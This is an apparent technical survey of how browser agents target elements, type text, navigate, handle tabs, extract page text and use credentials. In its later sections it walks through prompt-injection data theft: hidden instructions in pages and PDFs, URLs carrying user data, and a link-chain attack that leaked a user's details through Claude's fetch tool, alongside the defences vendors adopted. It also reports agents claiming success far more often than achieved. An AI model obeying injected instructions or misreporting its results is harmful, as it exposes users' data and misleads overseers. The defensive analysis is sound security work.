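However, the repair agent runs only when a program crashes, returns nothing or gives an obviously invalid answer. If a selector starts matching the wrong number in a table, the program might return a believable answer, and the agent would not repair the selector. The 5% therefore includes only visible failures. These programs only read pages, so a bad repair gives a wrong answer rather than an unwanted purchase.

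### How often selectors break in web tests

Most of the measurements come from tests that developers write for their own sites. Like a replaying agent, these tests have to find elements on a page that has changed since someone wrote the selector. *A Survey on Web Testing* (2025) notes that selectors can go out of date even when the page's behavior stays the same.

*ReproBreak* (Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 analysis by Hammoudi, Rothermel and Tonella of 1,065 test breakages across 453 versions of web applications. In that analysis, fragile selectors caused 73.6% of the breakages.

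Findings like this led researchers to write algorithms that produce sturdier selectors. One of these, ROBULA+, also from 2016, generates XPaths. According to *Beyond LLM-based test automation*, it prefers paths that start from an ancestor of the target over full paths from the top of the page. The shorter path depends on fewer details of the page, so fewer changes can break it.

Santos de Moura and colleagues then collected newer data from 359 open-source projects that use Playwright or Cypress, another testing tool. They found 9,572 places where developers had changed a selector, in 211 of the projects. Developers sometimes tidy up selectors that still work, so the researchers checked which changes had been necessary. They ran each test with the new selector and then with the old one, on the same version of the site. If only the old selector failed, they counted a break.

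This took a lot of manual work, and they managed it for four projects. Of the 580 changes they could check, 449 (77%) were real breaks. The rate ranged from 55% (48 of 88) in a NASA project to 96% (258 of 270) in angular-slickgrid, a table component that supplied more than half of all the breaks. The four projects came from the ten with the most selector changes, so they aren't typical.

For agents, the important distinction is between a selector that matches nothing and one that matches the wrong element. The dataset's classification doesn't separate them, because a test can fail either way. A test usually checks the result of its actions, so a wrong match tends to show up eventually even if it raises no error at first, but an agent on someone else's site may have no such check.

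### Replaying what an agent learned

*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested agents that save successful sequences of steps as "skills" and reuse them later. The agents learned skills on one version of GitLab, Magento or WordPress, then attempted 355 tasks under several kinds of change. One kind altered fonts, spacing, class names, other attributes and some tags, but not the site's functions.

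Under that change, average success across four skill-learning methods fell from 40.97% to 35.23%, and the share of failed skill calls rose from 9.83% to 16.70%. A pop-up that blocked the page until the agent dismissed it reduced success much more, to 18.69%.

The fall of nearly six points cannot be attributed to outdated selectors alone. The visual changes may also have confused the models, and two of the methods called fewer than one saved skill per six tasks, on average. Most of their actions came from a model working from the current page. Chen and colleagues treat the skill failure rate as a supplementary measure, partly because it is unstable when agents use so few skills.

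In one of their recorded failures, the agent had to find the newest pending order in Magento and had a saved skill for filtering orders by status. After the change, the skill's target was a table header instead of a selection control. The agent kept trying to select an option from the header, got a type error each time and ran out of steps. The error at least showed that the target was wrong, since a table header has no options to select. A plain click on the header might well have gone through without an error.

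Chen and colleagues had the software check candidate actions against the current page before choosing one, rather than repair the saved skills. With the same skills, average success rose from 37.90% to 41.26%. The gain is modest, but the method avoids one risk of self-healing, that a bad repair will overwrite a saved skill.

### Selectors that the model writes

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that wrote selectors as they went along. Each model received screenshots, the page's HTML and a history of its actions, and replied with a structured command containing a selector such as `button:has-text('Submit')`. The prompt suggested selecting by text, class, ID or attribute, and called for simple selectors without deep nesting. If selectors kept failing, the model could give screen coordinates instead.

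The models attempted 149 tasks on ten purpose-built websites, first in their normal state and then with six kinds of disruption. The score is the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a field correctly, rather than the share of tasks completed.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Normal sites | 54% |
| Decoy elements, altered attributes and other noise in the page code | 50% |
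| Text resized, elements rotated or moved | 46% |
| Clicks and typing sometimes fail | 46% |
| Pop-ups interrupt the task | 43% |
| Some clicks must be double clicks, and the page explains this | 31% |
| Some clicks must be double clicks, with no explanation | 26% |

Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint in every condition. The models date from 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

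Moving elements around on the screen did more harm than adding noise to the code, even though a selector like `#place-order` works wherever the button is. The model still had to decide what to click while looking at a distorted screenshot, and the coordinate fallback may also have contributed. Bai and colleagues didn't run the same models with another way of naming targets, so their results can't show whether selectors helped.

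In the double-click tests, an agent could select the right button and still fail, because a single click only highlighted it. In the version that did not explain the double-click requirement, 96% of runs contained the same action twice in a row, compared with 58% on the normal sites, and one agent repeated an action 92 times. Agents also claimed success far more often than they achieved it, by a factor of up to 5.3.

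Schiepanski and Piël (2025), in *Beyond Pixels*, argue for selectors over coordinates because a screen position is useless if the layout shifts after the model chooses it, while software can still find the element through the DOM. They didn't test this on a page that moved. Timing tests by Jiang and colleagues support the argument for agents that name elements, although those agents didn't write selectors. The argument doesn't hold for every selector. In the coupon button example, `#place-order` still works after the shift, but `//form/div[3]/button[2]` fails for much the same reason as a screen point, because it also relies on positions.

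Schiepanski and Piël tested a way to make HTML small enough for a model to read. Their algorithm, D2Snap, merges nested containers, converts formatted text to Markdown and drops the less informative sentences and attributes, but keeps buttons, fields and other controls. They took 52 page states from 18 web tasks and asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to name every element it would need to click.

| What the model received | How it named targets | Success | Average tokens |
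|---|---|---|---|
| Plain screenshot | Pixel coordinates | 0% | 2,294 |
| Screenshot and list with numbered elements | Number | 65% | 3,754 |
| The numbered list alone | Number | 63% | 1,461 |
| HTML cut off at about 8,000 tokens | CSS selector | 38% | 8,121 |
| D2Snap, smallest fixed setting | CSS selector | 67% | 7,178 |
| D2Snap, one of the best settings | CSS selector | 73% | 17,358 |

The 8-point lead over numbered screenshots amounts to about four of the 52 page states, and achieving it took more than four times as many tokens. The prompt also told the model to use an element's `data-uid` label if it had one. Such a label works much like an element index, so the comparison isn't purely between selectors and numbers.

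Schiepanski and Piël also scored the HTML conditions leniently, accepting the parent, child or sibling of a correct element. "Save for later" and "Place order" are siblings on the checkout form, so choosing the wrong one would have counted as a success.

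## Screen coordinates and descriptions in words

An agent can also name a target by giving its screen position or describing it in words, such as "the 'Place order' button". Neither method requires an element index or knowledge of the page's code, but in both cases other software has to turn what the model wrote into a click on a particular element.

### From a point in an image to a click

To click by position, the model reads a screenshot and returns a point, such as (700, 416). The executor converts the point to a position in the viewport, the visible part of the page, and sends a mouse event there. The agent in *Surfer 2* (2025) works this way with unaltered screenshots.

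The conversion matters because the model often sees a smaller image than the browser displays. Suppose the viewport is 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high, and the software shrinks the screenshot to 1,024 by 640. The executor then has to scale the point back up:

```
x = 700 × 1440 / 1024 ≈ 984
y = 416 × 900 / 640   = 585
```

Some systems avoid image pixels altogether. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) uses a grid that runs from 0 to 999 in each direction, whatever the image size. The executor therefore has to know which convention the model is using, because the same number can refer to three different places:

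| What 700 means | Calculation | Position in the viewport |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the viewport | None | 700 |
| Pixels in the shrunken image | 700 × 1440 / 1024 | 984 |
| Steps on a grid from 0 to 999 | 700 × 1440 / 999 | 1,009 |

The last two positions are only 25 pixels apart. A click at the wrong one might miss a small icon but still hit a wide button, so a developer could easily overlook the mistake in a quick test.

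Han found a larger error of this kind in the starting code for a web-agent competition. The code sent screenshots of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and read the model's coordinates as positions at that size. But the model's API first shrank each image to about 1,440 by 810, so every click landed at three quarters of the intended distance from the left and top edges. This put about 44% of the screen out of reach, and none of the 1,312 clicks in the first full run landed to the right of x = 1,440 or below y = 810.

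The fix was to shrink the images before sending them and multiply the model's coordinates by 4/3, so that (284, 396) became (379, 528). On a real page, clicks that had missed three targets by 122 to 189 pixels now landed within 5 pixels of them. The number of successes on 24 development tasks rose from 8 to 20. The new version included other changes, but Han attributes most of the gain to the coordinate fix. The model had already been pointing at the right places, although its failures looked like poor reasoning.

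### When the point lands on something else

A correctly converted point can still be wrong by the time of the click. Suppose "Place order" is at (984, 585) in the screenshot and the page then scrolls down by 100 pixels. The button moves up to y = 485, and the click lands on whatever used to be 100 pixels below it. If the user zooms in to 110% and the layout grows from the top left, the button moves to about (1083, 644). In practice, text also wraps differently after zooming, so the executor can't reliably correct the point by multiplying its coordinates by 1.1.

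An overlay can cause a wrong click even when the button hasn't moved. If a cookie notice appears over "Place order" after the screenshot is taken, the click lands on the notice and might press "Accept all". If the notice is already in the screenshot, the model can see it, which is an advantage over agents that work only from text snapshots. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) warns that text-only agents may click elements behind an open dialog, because the text may not show which elements are covered.

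If the model sees an image of the whole page, scrolling also makes the image's coordinates differ from the viewport's. A button 1,585 pixels from the top of the image is at y = 585 in the viewport after the page has scrolled down 1,000 pixels. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* therefore specifies that its web agent's coordinates start from the top left of the current viewport.

Small targets used to be a serious weakness of this method. Vardanyan, who runs a browser-agent company, tested OpenAI's Atlas browser in October 2025 on calendars whose cells were 24 pixels across. Atlas, which appeared to work from screenshots, often failed to select the right day and sometimes spent several minutes on one date. Numbering the cells on the screenshot didn't solve the problem, because the labels overlapped and made the image unreadable.

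The best models have improved a lot since then. NorthCUA's developers tested their models on ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of 1,581 targets in screenshots of professional desktop software. The largest model, Pro, found 93.3% of them, including 81 of the 88 targets less than 16 pixels on their shorter side. The smallest, Nano, found only 47 of those 88, so target size still matters for developers who choose a small model to save money.

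Wrong points are a harder problem because they raise no error. All 106 of Pro's misses were valid positions outside the target. If a button has been deleted, its selector matches nothing, but a point still lands somewhere. Models can learn to report that a target is missing. A second test of NorthCUA's models included 54 items whose target wasn't in the image, and Pro correctly reported this for 75.9% of them. When a model fails to report it, an agent looking for a "Save for later" button that the shop had removed might click something else.

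### Targets described in words

When a model issues a command such as `click("the Place order button")`, a separate step has to decide which element on the page the command refers to. That step may use a simple search for a button with that name or a second model that looks at the page.

This division causes problems when the finder has less information about the task than the first model. Suppose a basket contains a kettle and a toaster, each with its own "Remove" button, and the user wants to remove the toaster. If the first model writes only "the Remove button", the description matches both buttons. "The Remove button beside the toaster" would be enough, but the first model has to detect the ambiguity to write it. With an element index, each button would have its own number, so the first model would have to choose one.

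In Amazon Quick, an automation product, the person who sets up a click can identify the element by a description such as "Log In button", by an XPath selector, or by both, according to AWS's *Web browser* documentation. Descriptions are on by default. For typing into fields, AWS recommends starting with a description and switching to a selector only if necessary. Quick's steps for waiting for an element and for listing all matching elements accept only an XPath.

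If the finder can't reliably identify an element from its description, the action fails with a "LowConfidence" error. Failing is better than guessing, but the check only helps if the finder's confidence is low when it is wrong. AWS also warns that finding elements by description takes longer than using an XPath.

When both methods are on, Quick tries the XPath first and uses the description as a fallback. The fallback helps if the XPath matches nothing, but not if it now matches the wrong button, as in the coupon example. Going by the documentation, Quick would click that button without checking the description. Trying both methods and stopping if they disagree would catch this mistake but make each click slower.

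Quick can also compare screenshots to check whether an action worked, then retry if it didn't. This should catch a click that did nothing, but may miss a click on the wrong button.

### What each method can reach

With coordinates, an agent can reach anything visible in the viewport, including controls in canvases and embedded frames that an index list may omit. This matters in applications such as Google Sheets, Figma and Canva, which draw much of their interface on a canvas, according to Vardanyan.

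However, a visible control doesn't always respond to a physical click, as Han found with embedded frames. An agent using coordinates also has to scroll to a button further down the page before it can click it, whereas an element list may already include that button.

The main drawback of coordinates is that they don't identify the element. `click("16")` refers to an entry labelled "Place order", but `click(x=984, y=585)` doesn't show what the agent will click. The executor can use the browser to look up which element is at that point. Han's software does this after a click that changes nothing, and tells the model which element it hit and whether that element is clickable. The same lookup before a click could support a rule about buttons that spend money, but for a button drawn on a canvas it would return only the canvas.

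A point can also be used to find an element. Han's agent originally clicked a text box and typed, so a click that missed slightly sent the text to the wrong box or nowhere. Han added a `fill` command that takes a point, finds the editable element there, clears it, types the text and reads back the result. The model still works from the screenshot, but the executor acts on an element and can check whether the text arrived.

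NorthCUA's web agent offers both kinds of target. In its 24 commands, a `ref` is an element index from the latest snapshot:

| What the command acts on | Commands |
|---|---|
| Element reference | `web_click_ref`, `web_hover_ref`, `web_check_ref`, `web_uncheck_ref`, `web_get_text`, `web_fill_ref`, `web_select_option_ref`, `web_drag_ref` |
| Point in the viewport | `web_click_point`, `web_double_click_point`, `web_drag_point` |
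| Whatever has keyboard focus | `web_type_text`, `web_press` |
| Tab | `web_new_tab`, `web_close_tab`, `web_focus_tab` |
| Current page | `web_open`, `web_scroll`, `web_wait` |
| Nothing (the agent only observes) | `web_snapshot`, `web_screenshot`, `web_get_url`, `web_list_tabs` |
| The agent's own notes | `web_note` |

The agent can tick a box or choose from a dropdown only by reference, and it can double-click only by position. To type into a control drawn on a canvas, it has to click a point and then send text to whatever has focus. It can use a CSS selector only to specify what `web_wait` should wait for.

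The screenshot command can add numbered labels to help the model match the picture to the references. Both references and coordinates can become outdated, so NorthCUA's software filters out old ones when it summarizes earlier steps.

### Checking a target before acting

An agent that receives both a screenshot and an element list still has to work out which entry goes with which part of the picture. Software often draws a numbered box around every element, but on a crowded page the boxes cover things the model needs to see. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Act*, let the agent check a few elements at a time instead, using four commands that leave the page unchanged:

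- **Element focus** takes an element's number and draws a box around it on the screenshot. It can also supply a close-up.
- **Region focus** takes an area of the screenshot and shows which listed elements are in it.
- **Visual registration** gives a new number to a visible control that the list omits. If the agent then clicks that number, the software clicks the middle of the area the model marked.
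- **Memory commit** saves a short note about an element or area for later steps.

On the checkout form, the agent could ask to see element 16 and confirm that the box surrounds "Place order" before clicking it. Registration is a coordinate click with a label attached. The model writes that label, so it may not match what the control does.

Li and colleagues tested these commands on the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena:

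| Model | Standard interface | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, given instructions only | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given instructions only | 42.4% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, given instructions only | 24.6% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained to use the checks | 24.6% | 32.9% |

The small Qwen model did worse when it was only given instructions for the new commands. Training helped, and extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. After the first stage of training, the model reached 29.9%, compared with 22.3% for a version trained on similar data with the checks removed. Gemini 3 Pro's gain was uneven. Its score rose from 64.6% to 80.0% on classified advertisements but fell from 48.7% to 45.0% on the forum site. Each result comes from a single run.

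Li and colleagues then removed 30% of the interactive elements from the list while leaving them visible and working on the page. The standard Qwen agent fell to 16.0% and the trained agent to 27.1%, or 22.3% without registration. Registration added only 0.6 points when the list was complete, so its value depends on how many elements the scan misses.

The trained agent needed fewer browser actions but took about 244 seconds per task, up from 203. The extra checks protect more against misreading the page than against late changes to it, because the page can keep changing while they run.

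### Which differences come from the input

Comparisons between screenshot agents and DOM agents often change several things at once. For example, a leaderboard that Han reproduces lists Anthropic's screenshot-based agent at 47% and the DOM-based browser-use at 11%. But Anthropic's agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and browser-use used GPT-4o, a much older model, so the gap is weak evidence that screenshots work better than the DOM.

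Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, provide a much better comparison. They gave the same models 2,910 short tasks on common web controls such as date pickers, sliders and filterable tables. Three set-ups used the same BrowserGym-based software and allowed 20 actions per task:

| Model | Screenshot and accessibility tree, element numbers | Screenshot with numbered boxes, element numbers | Plain screenshot, coordinates |
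|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 74.7% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 73.5% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 54.4% | 50.5% |

The first two set-ups both use element numbers, so the difference between them comes from the input. Without the accessibility tree, five of the models scored between 2.5 and 4.6 points lower, but Qwen scored 22.6 points lower.

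Moving from numbered boxes to coordinates mainly changes the action format. GPT-5 mini lost 29.6 points with this change, while GPT-5.4 gained 6.8. Removing the boxes also uncovers parts of the page, which may account for some of the difference. GPT-5 mini could evidently handle most of these tasks from a picture when it could answer with a box number, so its main weakness was probably in giving positions.

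Guan and colleagues also ran the tasks through browser-use, which gave every model its highest score, up to 95.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. This result can't be credited to DOM access alone, because browser-use had more tools and could perform up to four actions per turn and 80 in total.

*D-GARA* (2025) separates targeting from input more directly, although it tests agents for general graphical interfaces rather than browser agents. The model chose the action from a screenshot in both set-ups, and the coordinates came either from the model or from a file describing the interface. Having to supply the coordinates lowered Gemini 2.5's success rate by almost 35%. For AgentCPM-GUI, a model trained to operate such interfaces, success fell only from 59.87% to 56.58%.

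By contrast, the small test by Schiepanski and Piël included two conditions that differed only in input, the numbered list with a screenshot and the list alone, and success did not differ significantly between them.

How useful a text tree is also depends on the site. *EntWorld* (2026) found that agents on business software did best with both a screenshot and an accessibility tree, next best with the tree alone and worst with screenshots alone. But it describes the tree as particularly inadequate for older business applications, whose accessibility information is often incomplete.

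Benchmarks can hide this problem by providing unusually good labels. In *HealthAdminBench*, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) give their tree-based agents stable test IDs for the controls in simulated hospital and insurance systems. They note that real systems typically don't expose such IDs, so an agent that depends on them may do worse in an actual hospital.

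## Typing, web addresses, tabs and page extraction

To send the kettle as a gift, the agent also has to write a message, perhaps look up an address in another tab, and read the shop's delivery terms. Most of these actions either take a free-text argument or return a lot of text to the model.

### How much an argument can carry

A choice among N options conveys at most log2(N) bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Printable ASCII (the letters, digits, punctuation marks and space on a US keyboard) has 95 characters, so a click and a short typed text compare like this:

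```
one click among 80 elements:  log2(80)        ≈ 6.3 bits
200 printable characters:     200 × log2(95)  ≈ 1,314 bits
```

An agent would need 208 clicks to convey as much information as that one string can. Ordinary English uses much less of the string's capacity because its letters are fairly predictable, but an agent doesn't have to write that way.

The executor can reject an element number that isn't on its list, but if the model types the wrong house number into a delivery address, the executor has nothing to compare it with, because almost any string is acceptable. Some sites limit the possible errors by replacing the text box with a fixed list, such as a dropdown of countries, which prevents misspellings.

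Free text also makes leaks easier, because a hijacked agent can put a whole address or password into one argument. Clicks leak data much more slowly, but an attacker who runs the site can see which link the agent opens, so each click reveals a little. Removing free text therefore protects long documents much better than short secrets. A six-digit login code, for example, has a million possible values, or about 20 bits, and four clicks among 80 links would be enough to convey it.

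### Typing

An executor can enter text by setting a field's value in one step or by sending keyboard events one key at a time. Playwright recommends the first method, `fill()`, for most input. Its `pressSequentially()` method sends all the key events for each character and is meant for pages with special keyboard handling. Grafana's *pressSequentially(text, [options])*, which documents the same method in a testing tool, gives input validation, autocomplete and character counters as examples.

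Suppose the checkout page suggests addresses as the customer types, and the shop records an address only when the customer picks a suggestion. If the agent sets the field's value in one step, the right text may appear in the box without the suggestions opening. The next snapshot would then look correct even though the shop has no address. Typing key by key opens the suggestions, but they may cover the next button, as they did in BrowserGym's "Google Search" example.

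Playwright's *Forms* documents a typing command for agents that fills in the whole text at once unless the model sets the `slowly` option to type key by key. The model therefore has to work out which method it needs from the page or from a failed attempt. Key-by-key typing also lets a page's scripts read each character as it arrives, so an agent that types a secret into a hostile page has disclosed it even if it then deletes the text.

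Typing commands also differ in whether they name a field. In BrowserGym, `fill("14", "Happy birthday, Mum")` names field 14, the gift message box, while `keyboard_type` types into whatever has focus. If the shop's support chat opens and takes focus first, `keyboard_type` enters the birthday message there.

Some executors delete existing text before typing. The sample code in *Computer Use*, Google's guide to operating a browser with Gemini models, presses Meta+A and Backspace before typing each piece of text. On a Mac, Meta+A selects everything, so this clears a search box as intended, but in an online word processor it would delete the user's document. On Windows and Linux, the usual shortcut is Ctrl+A, so the sample code would probably delete one character and add the new text to what was left.

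### Accidental submission

The Enter key has different effects in different places, including on one form. Suppose the checkout form also has a one-line box for a discount code:

| What has focus | Usual effect of Enter |
|---|---|
| The gift message, a multi-line box | Starts a new line |
| The discount code, a one-line box | Submits the form, as if the agent had pressed "Place order" |
| The "Save for later" button | Presses that button |
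| An address box with a suggestion highlighted | Accepts the suggestion |

An agent that types a discount code and presses Enter to apply it could therefore buy the kettle at full price.

The model may not have asked for Enter. The typing command pressed Enter by default in the Gemini 2.5 action space, which Google now labels as legacy, but it doesn't in the Gemini 3 models. The new default seems better for forms, since the model can add a missing Enter in one more step, while an unwanted Enter can cost money.

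The executor has to use the same default as the model. Google's sample code, which supports both generations, treats a missing `press_enter` argument as false. If Gemini 2.5 omits the argument, relying on a default of true, the text is typed but the form isn't submitted. This is safer than pressing Enter when the model didn't intend it, but the model might still use several steps diagnosing the failed search.

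In Steel's *Drive a browser with Gemini Computer Use*, the executor carries out the same legacy command by clicking, pressing Ctrl+A and Backspace, typing the text and pressing Enter, then pauses and takes a screenshot. If the click lands on the wrong box, the executor clears, fills and submits it before the model receives the next screenshot.

### Key combinations

A command for key combinations can do more than the small number of keys suggests, because its effects depend on the software that receives them. Steel's executor, for example, opens a web address by pressing Ctrl+L to focus Chrome's address bar, typing the address and pressing Enter. An agent with a shortcut command and a typing command can do the same, so removing `navigate` from its action space wouldn't reliably keep it on one site.

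The effect of a keyboard shortcut depends on how the executor delivers the keys. If it sends them only to the page, the browser's own controls may never receive Ctrl+L. If it sends them to the whole desktop, as a physical keyboard does, they can also reach the browser's settings or another program. A developer who wants to restrict shortcuts should list the permitted ones, because the forbidden ones vary with the browser and operating system.

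Counting an action's possible arguments understates how much text an agent can enter by copying and pasting. Ctrl+V is one choice from a short list of key combinations, but it can insert a document of any length. The document's text doesn't appear in the command, so a filter that looks for private data in typed text won't find it there.

### Web addresses and search queries

A click can only take the agent to pages that the current page links to, but a command such as `goto` accepts any address. The agent can therefore move from the shop to the user's webmail in one step, or try to open an address that the model hallucinated.

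A web address can carry data as well as name a destination. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the full address of each request and commonly logs it. If a malicious page gets a model to add the user's email address to the end of a link, the owner of the linked site can read it in the log. Loading an image or a link preview in the background is enough to send the data, even if the agent types nothing into the site and never mentions the email address to the user.

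One possible defence is a list of trusted sites. OpenAI considers this insufficient, partly because many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link can start at a trusted address and end at the attacker's. A strict list also produces frequent warnings, which may train people to click through them.

OpenAI instead checks whether its web crawler has already recorded the exact address. The crawler records public pages and has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address it has recorded probably doesn't contain a particular user's secrets. The agent can load such an address automatically. For any other address, the software prompts the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

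OpenAI has extended this approach beyond links in chats to navigation in its Atlas browser and to searches and navigation in its Deep Research tool (*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, OpenAI, 2026). When the software detects that a request would send information from the conversation to a third party, it either blocks the request or shows the user what would be sent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a similar check at Google that restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones.

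The check probably interrupts users more often in browser agents than in tools that only read public pages. An order-tracking page or a privately shared document may have an address that no crawler has seen. The software then has to warn the user about a harmless page, which OpenAI wanted to avoid.

Anthropic uses a different test for its web fetch tool, which retrieves a page's text without operating a browser. The tool accepts only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or in search results, so the model can't write a new address and fetch it (Anthropic, *Web fetch tool*). The tool also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, although 250 freely chosen characters could hold well over 1,000 bits. Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains.

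In 2026, the researcher Ayush Paul found one such risk in the tool, which originally also accepted links in pages it had fetched. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, a collection of posts about data theft through AI systems, describes how Paul built a site that led Claude through a series of links. Each link Claude chose revealed a little more about the user, and the site obtained their name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetches.

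The public-address check has the same weakness in principle. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that an attacker whose site has many indexed pages can still learn something from which ones the agent visits. With 1,000 indexed pages, each visit conveys at most about 10 bits, so an attacker would need 132 visits to obtain what 200 freely chosen characters could carry in one visit. The post suggests preventing an agent from requesting the same address twice in a session, which would make it harder to reuse a small set of pages. These rules make stealing a lot of data slow and conspicuous, but they don't protect information that fits in a few bits, such as whether the user has a particular illness.

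Search queries are also free text, and they go to the search provider even if the agent never opens a result. Willison describes a 2025 attack on the note-taking product Notion, whose search tool accepted web addresses as well as queries. Instructions hidden in a PDF led the agent to put client data into an address and pass that address to the search tool. Removing support for addresses would have blocked this method, but the search provider would still receive any data the agent put in an ordinary query.

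For people with especially sensitive data, OpenAI offers a stricter setting, described in *Lockdown Mode*, that limits web browsing in ChatGPT to cached copies. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, browsing with this setting sends no live requests outside the company's own network, so an attacker's server has nothing to log. But a browser agent can't, for example, place an order on a cached page, and Lockdown Mode turns agent mode off altogether.

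None of these rules about URLs restrict what an agent types. An agent can still open a public page whose URL contains no secrets and then type the user's address into its comment box.

### Tabs

BrowserGym's `click` and `fill` take no tab argument, so they act on whichever tab is active. If the agent has the shop open in one tab and the user's webmail in another, `click("16")` might click "Place order" in the first and "Delete" in the second.

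The agent normally receives a new snapshot after switching tabs, which should prevent this mistake. The risk is greater when it sends several commands in one response, or when a link unexpectedly opens a new tab. If the executor moves to the new tab, the remaining commands go to the wrong page. If it stays on the old tab, the next snapshot looks unchanged, so the model may treat the click as failed and repeat it, opening another copy of the page each time.

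Tab numbers can become stale, like element indices. If the software numbers tabs by position, closing tab 1 turns tab 2 into tab 1. Including a permanent tab identifier in each command would avoid the problem, since the executor could refuse to click if a different tab was active. There don't seem to be any published measurements of how often agents confuse tabs, so it's hard to say how much this would help.

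Text from a shop page in one tab and a webmail page in another can end up in the same prompt, so the same-origin policy doesn't keep the tabs apart for the agent. Closing the webmail tab doesn't remove its text from the agent's history. An attacker can then use a review on the shop page to ask the agent for something it read in the user's email, and so begin to steal data across sites.

The pages an agent can read together depend partly on which browser it controls. *browser-use 1.0.8* (Zunic, 2026) lists one mode that connects to the user's open Chrome window, with all its logins, and another that starts a fresh browser with a temporary profile. The fresh browser doesn't have those logins, so a webmail tab there shows only a login page.

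Chrome's design also filters what the model receives from a single tab. According to Parker, the model doesn't receive an embedded frame if the frame's origin isn't relevant to the task. A shop page can contain advertisements from several companies, so one tab may hold text from sources that the address bar doesn't show.

### Extracting text from a page

Agents often need page content that the trimmed snapshot omits, such as the full delivery terms. An extraction action can return the page's raw text, or a second model can process the page and return only the requested information.

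Raw text doesn't depend on a second model's judgement, but it takes up a lot of the prompt. Anthropic estimates about 2,500 tokens for an average web page, 25,000 for a large documentation page and 125,000 for a 500-kilobyte research paper. Developers can set a limit, and the tool cuts off anything beyond it. With the 100,000-token limit in Anthropic's example, the tool would cut roughly the last fifth of that paper, which might include a table needed for the task.

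A newer version of the tool lets Claude write code that filters the text before it enters the prompt. The filter can copy passages exactly, but it can also miss relevant ones. If the code keeps only paragraphs that contain the word "delivery", it drops the paragraph "shipping to islands costs extra".

The version of browser-use with a fixed list of actions has an `extract` command that uses a language model. The model handles differences in wording better, but its summary can omit a condition or add something the page doesn't contain. Suppose the kettle costs £40, or £32 with a monthly subscription to descaling tablets. When asked for the price, the extraction model might return only "£32". The model that chooses the agent's actions would then not see the subscription condition, and it may place an order that the user would have refused.

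Stagehand, another library for browser agents, lets developers give its `extract()` command a schema, which is a fixed set of fields for the answer. A schema can require a price to be a number, but it doesn't ensure that the number is correct. If the page gives no price, requiring one may even make the model more likely to invent it.

Quotations help more, because software or a person can check that the quoted passage exists. Anthropic's fetch tool, for example, can attach the exact passage and its position in the document to a claim. This check catches invented content better than omissions, because an accurate quotation of "£32" can still leave out the subscription. Published error rates for extraction by browser agents are hard to find, so a developer who relies on extraction for prices or legal terms should probably test it on the pages the agent will read.

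Anthropic's tool doesn't support pages that build their content with JavaScript, and it may return an outdated cached copy. An agent that extracts text from the page open in its browser avoids both problems, although the text can still change before the agent acts.

Extraction can also pick up text that people can't see. Willison describes malicious instructions in white letters on a white background and others in a one-pixel font. A screenshot would show little or nothing of either, but software that reads the document would extract both as ordinary text. Filtering out hidden elements wouldn't remove this text, because the page doesn't mark it as hidden. The software would have to compare colours and sizes, or check the extracted text against an image of the page.

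A second model given the page also reads the hidden instructions, but restricting its answer to a narrow form can reduce what reaches the first model. For example, a field that accepts only a number could still pass on a false price, but not a paragraph telling the agent to open the user's email.

### Credential placeholders

Free-text arguments are risky for passwords. If the user writes a password in the request, it enters the model's prompt, and a hijacked agent can type it anywhere. A credential placeholder keeps the password out of the prompt by giving the model only the secret's name. The model outputs `password`, and the executor looks up the value and types it. Choosing among three stored secrets conveys at most 1.6 bits, however long the passwords are.

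In an older version of browser-use, the model wrote placeholders such as `x_user` and `x_pass` as ordinary text, and Browser Use replaced them with the real values after the model finished its response. Version 1.0, released in November 2026, has a separate command for secrets, `type_secret('password')`. According to Browser Use's *Sensitive data*, trying to send one of the old placeholder tags to the page now raises an error, so the agent can't type the tag itself into a login form.

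For six-digit codes from an authenticator app, the software stores the seed that generates the codes and types only the current code. A code expires quickly, but anyone who obtained the seed could keep generating new ones.

Developers can also restrict a secret to particular domains. Before typing it, the software checks the address of the frame that will receive the keystrokes. It gets this address from the browser rather than from the page's scripts. If it can't identify the frame, it doesn't type a restricted secret. In Browser Use's hosted service, if a shop takes card numbers through a payment company's embedded frame, the developer must allow the payment company's domain as well as the shop's.

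However, a domain check doesn't verify that the agent has chosen the right field. It passes even if the agent types the password into a public comment box on the correct site.

The larger limitation is that the value has to appear in the page, where the agent may be able to read it. Browser Use replaces known secrets with their names in text that returns to the model, including copies that are reversed or in common encodings such as base64. It doesn't redact screenshots, so a password in a visible field can reach the model as a picture. Code can also read the field's value, and the Python that the agent writes in version 1.0 can read the secret from the program's memory. The feature keeps passwords out of prompts during normal use, but Browser Use says it is "not a sandbox", and it can't stop a hijacked agent that looks for them.

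A password manager can provide stronger protection by handling the whole login. With 1Password's integration for Claude, the agent requests a login and the user approves it in the 1Password app. The agent stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the login, submits the form and verifies the submission. If the submission fails, 1Password clears the fields before the agent resumes. 1Password fills in a login only on a page that matches the website saved with it. The agent receives the username and the result of the attempt, but not the password.

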